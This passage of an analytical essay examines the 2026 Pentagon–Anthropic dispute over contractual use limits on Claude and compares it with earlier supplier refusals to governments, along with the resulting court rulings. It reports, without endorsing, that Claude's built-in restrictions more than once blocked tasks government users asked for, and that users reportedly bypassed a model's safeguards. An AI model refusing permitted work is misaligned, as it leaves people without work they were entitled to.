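Removal took about 220 days and ended more than a month late. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's findings, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The June entry, from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), indicates that the department was still choosing between models more than three months after the break. The hardest part may not have been the slowest, since Michael told Vincent in September that the work in Maven had moved "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de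 Anthropic* (2026) describes Claude analysing intelligence data in that system.

For most of that time, the military still relied on the supplier it had blacklisted. Insiders told Axios that it used Claude extensively in the Iran war. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. In his earlier refusal, Amodei had offered continued supply on Anthropic's proposed terms, including the two exceptions. If the Pentagon accepted that offer, it fought a war using a model under limits it had called unworkable. This would suggest that the limits did not interfere with any operation the Pentagon badly wanted to carry out, at least in that period.

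Anthropic also gave up most of its bargaining power by promising continuity. A sole supplier is strongest when the buyer cannot tolerate a gap in service, and Anthropic had ruled one out. It had good reasons, since cutting off soldiers during a war could have endangered lives, damaged the company's reputation and supported the claim that it was a security risk. But the promise let the Pentagon look for a replacement at its own pace, with almost no disruption.

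At least one agency apparently chose to keep using Anthropic's technology. Breaking Defense noted in May that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had not released to the public. This is a single report about a secretive agency. If it was right, a government that had banned a supplier still made an exception where the product had no equal, as one would expect when *d*, the value of a supplier's lead, is large. The NSA's use is weak evidence about the ordinary text analysis that makes up much of the Pentagon's demand, because rival models were close to Anthropic's there.

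Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells the platform that the Pentagon plugs its models into, so Sankar has an interest in showing that models are interchangeable. No independent comparison of the military's performance before and after the change is public.

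By September the military had models that did not exist in February. Any of these could have been better than the Claude model it gave up but worse than the one it could have had by September. The speed of the move is therefore weak evidence of how much capability the Pentagon gave up.

Michael told reporters that relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", since any single lab might fall behind the frontier. A buyer that believes this will pay for a second supplier even if it has no dispute with the first.

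### What the dispute cost the companies

The designation was narrower than the blanket ban Hegseth had threatened. Amodei reads the formal letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, which would still allow defence contractors to use Claude for other work. He said the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected.

The insiders who spoke to Axios nevertheless expected a lasting blacklisting to cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. That is at least 50 times the ceiling on its Pentagon contract, and presumably includes lost business from companies that would avoid Claude to stay on good terms with the government. The forecast is anonymous, and its sources may have wanted to push the two sides into a deal.

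Despite the designation, Anthropic went public in November 2026 (Hof 2026, *Anthropic goes public, but is it too late*). By Kahn's account, the company had been considering in February an offering in 2027 at the earliest. The prospectus included official hostility among its risk factors, which ran to 94 pages by McKim's count (2026, *The two most interesting risks to Anthropic*). We cannot observe what Anthropic would have been worth without the designation, and the general boom in AI could easily have hidden a loss of a few tens of billions of dollars.

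The public response favoured Anthropic at first. In the days after the OpenAI deal, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% and Claude was briefly the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. Few people normally uninstall a popular app each day, so this near-quadrupling may have removed only a small share of ChatGPT's users. Still, some consumers rewarded a lab for acting on principle, as the Swiss buyers did in the market experiment. Most of them probably paid nothing or a small subscription fee, and they seem unlikely to have made up for a government market worth billions on their own.

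OpenAI gained a place on the classified networks and, from the end of August, on the unclassified platform, which had over 1.3 million users by May. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the latter addition as long anticipated. The amount the Pentagon pays OpenAI for it is not public. The drawbacks for OpenAI were a week of bad publicity and an amended contract, neither of which looks lasting.

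The visible consequences of Anthropic's refusal were the loss of a small customer, a long lawsuit and a lasting quarrel with the government. From this evidence, other labs could reasonably conclude either that a firm with Anthropic's commercial sales can refuse and withstand the damage, or that refusing makes a powerful enemy.

### Where the talks stand

Sources on both sides told Axios in March that a compromise was possible. Under one proposal, Anthropic would accept some language on lawful use and donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. The donation would have been a payment unrelated to the contract, which Nash's theory predicts when one side cares more about a term than the other. The parties did not pursue the idea publicly. People close to Hegseth said there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic agreed to allow any lawful use.

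The dispute then moved into the courts, with mixed results for Anthropic. On 5 September the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported Michael's statement that the designation stood, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken publicly about the company. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling against it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Six days later, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported Michael's view that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. By early December neither side had announced new talks.

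Michael's influence over the labs has meanwhile grown. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, where he handles relations with the labs and their incident reporting. He said the government would use export controls on labs that did not cooperate, and gave Anthropic as an example. By his account, the company refused to withdraw a model after the government learned that users had bypassed the model's safeguards, and the government imposed export controls on the company within two hours.

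In that story, the government was in effect seeking an assurance term, since it was asking a supplier to act on a safety failure. This is only Michael's side, but by his account a leading lab with few competitors resisted a safety request and lost almost immediately, because the government used a power unrelated to buying the product. Having few competitors may give a lab leverage over a customer, but much less over a regulator.

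### Market pressure or politics

The number of suppliers cannot explain why the Pentagon stopped accepting Anthropic's two use limits when it did. The Pentagon had the same four labs under contract in July 2025 and in February 2026, and it accepted the limits for the first part of that period. Anthropic's position on the classified networks was, if anything, stronger in February, after months of integration. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that a lab cannot keep a use limit while rivals are willing to sell without one.

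The market better explains why the Pentagon was able to leave. With xAI willing and OpenAI close to signing, officials could expect a usable substitute within months. Their simultaneous negotiations with the other labs also gave them a reason to accept a painful switch. One official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those talks. In Anton and Yao's model, a weapons buyer sometimes cancels a good programme for the same reason.

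But several facts fit a commercial explanation badly. By the Pentagon's account, mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and the exceptions had apparently not obstructed any mission, so *r*, the burden of the limits on the government, should have been small. Within three days of the break, the Pentagon gave OpenAI explicit language on surveillance. It also blacklisted its former supplier, which a customer who has found another seller does not normally need to do.

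The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's because officials objected in principle to a company's judgment overriding the law. OpenAI's clauses mostly point back to the government's own rules, while Anthropic's exceptions would have applied whatever the law allowed. Or officials may simply have disliked Anthropic. The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly accused it of "woke AI" and of scaremongering to win favourable regulation. Axios' sources said that almost everyone involved in the talks thought there would have been a deal if not for Hegseth and Amodei personally.

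Offering Anthropic OpenAI's exact terms would have helped to show whether the Pentagon was acting out of hostility. OpenAI said that it asked the Pentagon to make its terms available to every lab and to try to resolve things with Anthropic. Axios thought it doubtful that OpenAI's language would have satisfied Anthropic, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon ever offered it. Michael's "very close" email of 4 March is some evidence against pure hostility, since he was still trying to agree on wording after Hegseth had announced the designation. His refusal in October to discuss a return is weak evidence of hostility, because the Pentagon had finished replacing Claude by then and even a neutral buyer would have lost interest.

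The other labs do not provide a clean comparison either. xAI was willing to drop limits and was on good terms with the administration, and its founder had himself attacked Anthropic as "woke." Anthropic was unwilling and on bad terms. The 2026 negotiations included no lab that the administration liked but that insisted on firm limits, which would show whether the market matters by itself, and no disliked lab that accepted everything, which would show whether politics does.

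OpenAI's contract is a more promising test. OpenAI won its surveillance terms and kept its safety software when the Pentagon had just dismissed its only frontier lab ready for classified work and had no replacement ready. When those terms next come up for renewal, the Pentagon will be able to turn to Google, xAI and perhaps a model it can run without any lab's help. If OpenAI keeps its terms then, it will have shown that a lab with a tolerable relationship with the government can keep modest limits even when rivals are willing to work without them. If the Pentagon removes them, OpenAI probably won them only because the Pentagon was in a hurry for a few weeks.

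## Other suppliers that refused a government use

Other suppliers refused governments before Anthropic did, so there has been more time to see the results. A search company, several drug makers and a rocket company have each told a government that it could not have, or could not keep, something it was using. In each case it matters how many other suppliers could do the job, how long the government took to switch, and whether the supplier kept both the sale and its limit on use.

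### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. The contract ran through a reseller, ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had used this arrangement to try to conceal it. Google executives played it down as a $9 million deal, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. At least a dozen employees quit in protest. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June 2018 that the contract would lapse the following March. Google did not offer to continue with a limit on targeting, so the case doesn't show whether the Pentagon would have accepted one.

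The Pentagon had nine months' notice and several firms to choose from. Microsoft started work in 2019 on a $30 million subcontract, and Amazon in 2020 on a $20 million one (Data Center Dynamics). Both subcontracts again went through ECS Federal, and neither named Maven, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Palantir had also taken up the project by December 2019, according to AI News (2019). Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that any firm simply took over from Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft went on to do, and another contractor's work on Maven reportedly failed. But the programme survived. Its software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System,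 and What Does It Do?*

Many other firms were willing to do the work when Google left the market. The Pentagon later certified one of them, Palantir, as the only possible supplier of that software, because competing systems lacked the many connections to military data that Palantir's had.

Google has since returned to military work, and in 2026 it agreed to "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. Google has not published the contract, but Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports some of its wording. The contract describes Google's technology as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any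 technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use.

Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand, but management went ahead. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder, and that layoffs had weakened employees' position across the industry. In the bargaining model, these changes lowered *c*, the lab's cost of dropping a limit. Google could also point to OpenAI and xAI, which had already accepted similar terms. Employees' weaker position and rivals' willingness to accept both pushed Google towards accepting, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

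### Police facial recognition

In 2018 Columbia Journalism Review noted that Amazon was pitching its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police forces and intelligence agencies. Two years later, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, three large companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days of each other. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, then extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

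Few police departments had to replace their facial recognition software. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to them, and specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI stayed in the market. Clearview's chief executive said that summer that more than 2,400 police agencies used its software. The specialists were not an inferior choice. NEC and Idemia had submitted their algorithms to the US government's accuracy tests, which Amazon had not done. In the bargaining model, *d* and *s* were both close to zero, so the police could ignore the refusal.

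The refusal by firms including Microsoft and Amazon to sell facial recognition to police came closest in these cases to an industry-wide stand. It had little effect on what police could do because they relied on other vendors, such as Clearview. Microsoft at least seems to have understood this, since it asked for a law, which would have bound Clearview too. Amazon paused its sales for a year to give Congress time to pass one, but Congress did not. Some cities did better on their own. San Francisco, for example, barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and that kind of ban applies whichever vendor is selling.

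### Microsoft and Unit 8200

*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises an investigation by The Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. The investigation found that from 2022 Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources told the reporters that the unit did not have the capacity to store an entire population's calls itself. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

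Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 the company reviewed its dealings with Israel's defence ministry and found no breach, but warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds (Microsoft (2025)). After the Guardian's story appeared on 6 August, Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and seven weeks later it disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

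Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers looked at the ministry's data, because the company promises its customers privacy. They reviewed Microsoft's own financial records, documents and emails. Smith (2025) announced the decision in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* and thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The limit had been in the contract for years, but Microsoft enforced it only after journalists reported a breach. A lab whose model runs on a classified network would probably depend on leaks even more, and anyone who leaked would face prison.

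Israel had two ready substitutes, Amazon and Google, which had held its main government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, since 2021. Military officials told Israeli reporters that the unit had backed up its data before the cut-off and that operations were undamaged. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* also reports that the unit lost no information. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to move the trove to Amazon. The officials and intelligence sources had a reason to play down the damage, but Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* argued that there was no easy alternative, because moving meant transferring vast amounts of data and adapting to a new platform. Eight months after the cut-off, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported estimates that defence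 units had shifted a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

Israel had prepared for such refusals when it awarded the Nimbus contract. A finance ministry lawyer said then that the suppliers could neither halt their services nor deny them to particular government bodies (Data Center Dynamics). According to leaked documents described by The Wire, the contract also bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use, even where it breaks their terms of service, and imposes heavy financial penalties if they do. Under these terms, Israel may use any service so long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to an "any lawful use" clause, five years before the Pentagon's. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they accepted these conditions. Israel's finance ministry said it would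 not legitimise the claims by disclosing commercial terms, and Google said its own terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the deal.

Microsoft partly prevailed. It kept its rule, although Unit 8200, as far as outsiders can tell, kept its recordings. Globes reports that both sides want to renew the ministry's contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, covering mainly desktop software. The ministry had resisted pressure from other parts of the Israeli government to replace that software with Google's. Microsoft therefore lost the business its rule affected but kept the products that were hardest for the ministry to replace.

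### Execution drugs

Suppliers' refusals did far more to delay executions in the United States. For decades most states used sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic, which only one American company, Hospira, still made. When Hospira tried to move production to Italy, it could not assure Italian officials that prisons would not get the drug, and it stopped making it. Arizona and California bought the drug through a company in London until the British government stopped the exports (Marris, in *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*). States turned to another sedative, pentobarbital. In 2011 its Danish maker, Lundbeck, said it would deny the drug to prisons in states that were carrying out executions, according to Inter Press Service. In 2016 Pfizer announced a ban on the use of its drugs in executions.

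These companies had to control a product after they had sold it, as a lab does when it sells through a contractor. Scientific American describes one manufacturer that made its distributors sign agreements not to sell to prisons for unapproved uses, and promised to "aggressively reclaim" any drugs that got through, for a full refund. In Ohio, drug companies threatened to stop selling medicines to the state if they found that any had gone to executions. The threat was serious because Ohio needed medicines for far more people than it planned to execute. The Pentagon later used the same tactic against a supplier, when it threatened Anthropic's business with other customers to win an argument about one contract.

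States looked for other ways to get lethal injection drugs. In 2011 federal agents seized illegally imported doses in South Carolina and other states, and over the next year Idaho officials flew on private planes with thousands of dollars in cash to buy drugs from pharmacies in Utah and Washington (KFF Health News). Florida switched to a different drug. Missouri and South Dakota used compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order, according to ABA Journal's *States keep mum on where lethal injection drugs are made*. To protect such suppliers, more than a dozen states passed laws hiding their identities. All 17 states that executed anyone between January 2011 and August 2018 withheld some information about how they carried out the executions (KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*).

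Secrecy helped because publicity had deterred most suppliers. Officials said the laws protected suppliers from harassment, but Baich, a critic of the laws quoted by The Intercept (2016), said states had never proved that anyone had harassed a manufacturer. Secrecy also made the drugs harder to check. A refusal that began as a use limit therefore left the public with less assurance about the product, because states moved from large regulated factories to small pharmacies whose names were secret.

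Even with secrecy, states could not always find a seller. Alabama asked about 30 compounding pharmacies and all of them refused (Death Penalty Information Center). If each had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all 30 would have refused only about 4% of the time. A Virginia pharmacist who turned down that state's request said, "No one will do it." This is the opposite of the replacement excuse, that someone else will sell if one pharmacist won't, and it suggests a clear norm within the profession. But a state needs only one seller, and the country has thousands of compounding pharmacies.

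The time needed to find replacement drugs varied by state. Texas barely paused. Ohio's governor halted executions in 2020 because officials could not find the drugs, even though the state had a secrecy law. South Carolina went 13 years without an execution, passed a secrecy law in 2023, obtained pentobarbital within months and resumed executions in 2024. Some states also changed the method. Alabama used nitrogen gas for the first time in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. Nationwide, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016 and were back above 40 in 2025. They had been declining since 1999 for other reasons, including falling public support, so the drug makers' refusals explain only part of the drop.

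### SpaceX

SpaceX is the US government's main supplier of rocket launches. In June 2025, after falling out with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon capsule, but backed down soon afterwards when another X user advised him to cool off (The War Zone's *This Is How U.S. National Security Has Become Dependent On SpaceX*). Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia to reach the International Space Station (Fortune's *Musk's threat to decommission Dragon space capsule would leave NASA dependent* (2025)).

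The White House then ordered a review of about $22 billion in SpaceX contracts. On 9 June an official asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" listing each contract's value and the available alternatives (*Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut*, 2025). That amounts to asking each agency for its *d* + *s*. Officials concluded that most of the contracts were essential to the Pentagon and NASA (Semafor, *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat*, 2025).

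Neither threat was believable for long because carrying it out would have hurt the side that made it, so the terms didn't change. The episode is good evidence that a near-sole supplier is safe from being dropped. It doesn't show that such a supplier could impose a use limit, because SpaceX was protecting its contracts, not a rule about how the government could use its rockets. The government's later moves were preparation for another dispute. Pentagon officials considered giving SpaceX a smaller role in a planned missile defence system (KSL's *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*), and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked what the contingency plans were if the company stopped delivering.

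SpaceX had enforced a use limit three years earlier. In September 2022 Musk declined an emergency request to switch on Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, near Crimea, where Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet with drones. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The refusal stood. Ukraine's army depended on Starlink, had no substitute it could use that week, and kept using the service elsewhere. In June 2023 the Pentagon bought Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract, which gave the American government more say over the service.

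### Comparing the cases

| Case | Real substitutes | Time to replace | Did the supplier prevail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, drone analysis, 2018 | Several | Under two years, with nine months' notice | No. It left, and the work continued |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, police facial recognition, 2020 | Many specialists | Almost none needed | No. Police kept using rivals |
| Microsoft, Israeli surveillance, 2025 | Two, already under contract | Weeks for the data, by officials' account; months for other systems | Partly. It kept its rule and a smaller business |
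| Drug makers, executions, from 2011 | Few manufacturers, then small pharmacies | Months to 13 years, depending on the state | Mostly, for their own products. Executions slowed and then recovered |
| SpaceX, Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | None in time | Not possible | Yes |
| SpaceX, Dragon, 2025 | None in the United States | Not attempted | No use limit at stake. It kept its contracts |
| Anthropic, Pentagon, 2026 | None on classified networks at the break, several within months | About 220 days | No |

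The number of substitute suppliers predicts fairly well how long a refusal delays a government. Two or three willing rivals were enough to keep the delay short, which fits the Zurich experiment. In the drug case, which had few suppliers, the delay lasted years, but only because nearly all of them refused and European governments supported some of them.

Concentration predicts less well whether a supplier can keep both its limit and the sale. Starlink is the only clear success, and in that case the user needed an answer within hours. Anthropic's monopoly on the classified networks was as complete as Starlink's in Ukraine, but the Pentagon could plan over months, and Anthropic had promised not to cut it off in the meantime. The outcome seems to depend on whether the government can find a substitute before it needs one, and the urgency of the use affects that as much as the number of firms does.

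Governments also adapt to refusals, sometimes before they happen. Israel wrote its ban on service cuts in 2021, before Microsoft had cut anything. States passed secrecy laws, the Pentagon took over the Starlink contract, and after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief said the department would never again be "single-threaded" with any one model. A use limit that succeeds once therefore gives the buyer a reason to prevent the next supplier from imposing one.

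These seven cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for having made the news, and the missing cases could bias it in either direction. Some refusals stay private. Microsoft disclosed in 2025 that after the Hamas attack of October 2023 it had approved some Israeli requests for emergency help and denied others. It might never have mentioned the denials if its employees had not been protesting. If officials usually drop a request once a supplier objects, the public record overstates how often suppliers lose. Some concessions stay private too. We know the Nimbus terms only because someone leaked them, and Google's work on Maven was secret for its first six months. If many suppliers sign such terms without objecting, the public record makes suppliers look more principled than they are. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

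A state that cannot find an execution drug can wait, as Ohio has for years, but a military at war can't. That gives the military's suppliers more leverage in the short run, but it also makes the military angrier and more willing to use its other powers. The drug makers were dealing with prison departments, which had no way to hurt Pfizer. The Pentagon also went after Anthropic's other customers, which the government did not do to the refusing company in any of the earlier cases. Google walked away from Maven in 2018 and was still one of the four labs that the Pentagon hired in 2025. A lab that looked only at that history would have underestimated how much refusing could hurt it in 2026.

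## What governments can impose by law and contract rule

A government that dislikes a seller's terms can do more than accept them or buy elsewhere. It can bar the seller from its contractors' systems, order it to produce, halt its sales, or write the disputed term into every contract it signs. These powers give it leverage even when no rival supplier has improved. Since January 2026, American officials have used or threatened all of them in dealing with Anthropic, and two courts have disagreed about whether the officials treated the company lawfully.

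### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes at once. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code protects the Pentagon's national security systems, and Congress's worry in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left those systems open to attack led to it. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade group that backed Anthropic in court. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places.

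| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
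| Result | Judge set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld the exclusion 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The wording matters because Anthropic is an American company, and nobody in the litigation has tied it to a foreign enemy. "Subvert" also suggests bad intent more strongly than "manipulate."

Hegseth's post of 27 February went well beyond the safety of government systems, the subject of both laws. In it, he told every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Trump had posted his own order an hour earlier, and within days agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to comply with it. State Department staff passed on an instruction to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS".

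### The California ruling

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. She also found that it had denied the company a fair process before acting and had violated section 3252. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

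The government's written case consisted of a four-page memo by Emil Michael, dated three days after the two posts it was meant to justify. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test any new version before it replaces the old one. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

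The remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic. Michael's memo had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that raised the risk, which made it hard to deny that speech had played a part. Lin also thought that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Michael was still trading contract language with Amodei on 4 March, and in April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

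Anthropic's two limits on military use were "purely contractual", according to the court record, which helps to settle a point that people close to the talks had disputed. The company could not enforce the limits through software or see the Pentagon's prompts. The version of Claude for national security customers scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The limits therefore depended on the Pentagon and its contractors keeping their word, and on somebody reporting any breach.

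Michael's complaint that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role" in operations seems to stem from Anthropic's attempt to be flexible. He said in a later declaration that its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call in real time to request an exception to a limit. Deciding on those requests would have given Anthropic a say in operations, which a fixed ban would not have done. A lab that wants a use limit to survive may do better to define it narrowly and offer no exceptions.

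Section 3252 restricts court review of decisions made under it. Lawfare argued that this restriction could not protect actions the statute never authorised, and Lin found that nothing in the statute let Hegseth order contractors to drop Anthropic from unrelated work. She did not force the Pentagon to buy Claude, and wrote that it was free to choose its AI vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

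### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had offered evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war.

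At the hearing in May, the government relied less on the kill switch. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her argument has some force, because even a buyer content with today's two limits might worry that a supplier will add a third once it is harder to replace. Bargaining theorists call this the hold-up problem.

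In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. He gave "manipulate" its dictionary meaning, to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and read "deny" as declining to grant or allow. On that reading, a supplier that trains its model to refuse a task may be a supply-chain risk however good its reasons, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic cannot change a model once it is installed, but that did not help its case, because the Pentagon needs new versions and Anthropic shapes each one in training.

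The majority also found that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had looked at one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The two courts drew different lessons from this kind of failure because Lin asked whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own product, while Katsas asked whether the product might fail the military for any reason, including a well-meant one.

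Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon should have considered milder measures. Katsas accepted Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. He held that the lack of advance notice did no harm because Anthropic later had a chance to reply and did not change Hegseth's mind.

The sharpest conflict with the California ruling is over retaliation. Anthropic had to show that its speech caused the exclusion. Katsas reasoned from the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still hired it. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against the company only once he refused the contract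 term.

This is a good argument that the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is a weaker argument that publicity was irrelevant, because Amodei refused in public one day before the designation, and Michael's memo complained about the press coverage. If Anthropic had turned down the same clause in a private email, the Pentagon would probably still have dropped the company but might not have blacklisted it, though neither court could observe that case. The majority was also more willing to defer to officials on national security, and wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks of new technology.

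Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act and did not decide the free speech question. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had enforced its terms openly. CCIA quotes her objection that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon dislikes presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She warned that any lab that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

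Her warning applies particularly to OpenAI, whose cloud-only supply and blocking software give it more power to "deny" a function during an operation than Anthropic had. If the definition depends on what a supplier does rather than why, OpenAI fits it better than Anthropic did, and the only difference in OpenAI's favor is the Pentagon's goodwill.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, since that law has a narrower definition. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary, although Congress's own discussions describe a different threat. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those urging a rehearing. In November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed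 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling elsewhere make a rehearing more likely.

### How much threat the rulings leave

The rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but not order those contractors to boycott Anthropic altogether. This difference can change whether a lab gives in. In the earlier example, a lab loses 30 by dropping its limit and 50 by keeping it, so it gives in when the price cannot move. If 35 of that 50 comes from the boycott and 15 from exclusion from government systems, and courts strike down only the boycott, the lab loses just 15 by keeping the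 limit and holds out.

Lin's ruling on the boycott probably matters more to a lab with large commercial sales than the ruling it lost in Washington. But exclusion from government contracts would by itself ruin a company that depends on government as much as Palantir does.

Legal protection is worth less when it comes late. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim, made in a lawsuit, that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The record stock market listing that followed casts some doubt on that figure. But a smaller lab might not survive six months of customers wondering whether they may use its product, even if it eventually won in court. It would probably concede before a judge heard the case.

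### Ordering a company to supply, or to stop

At the meeting on 24 February, by Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He then threatened to use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. He would have had little reason to compel Anthropic if the other vendors had been adequate that week.

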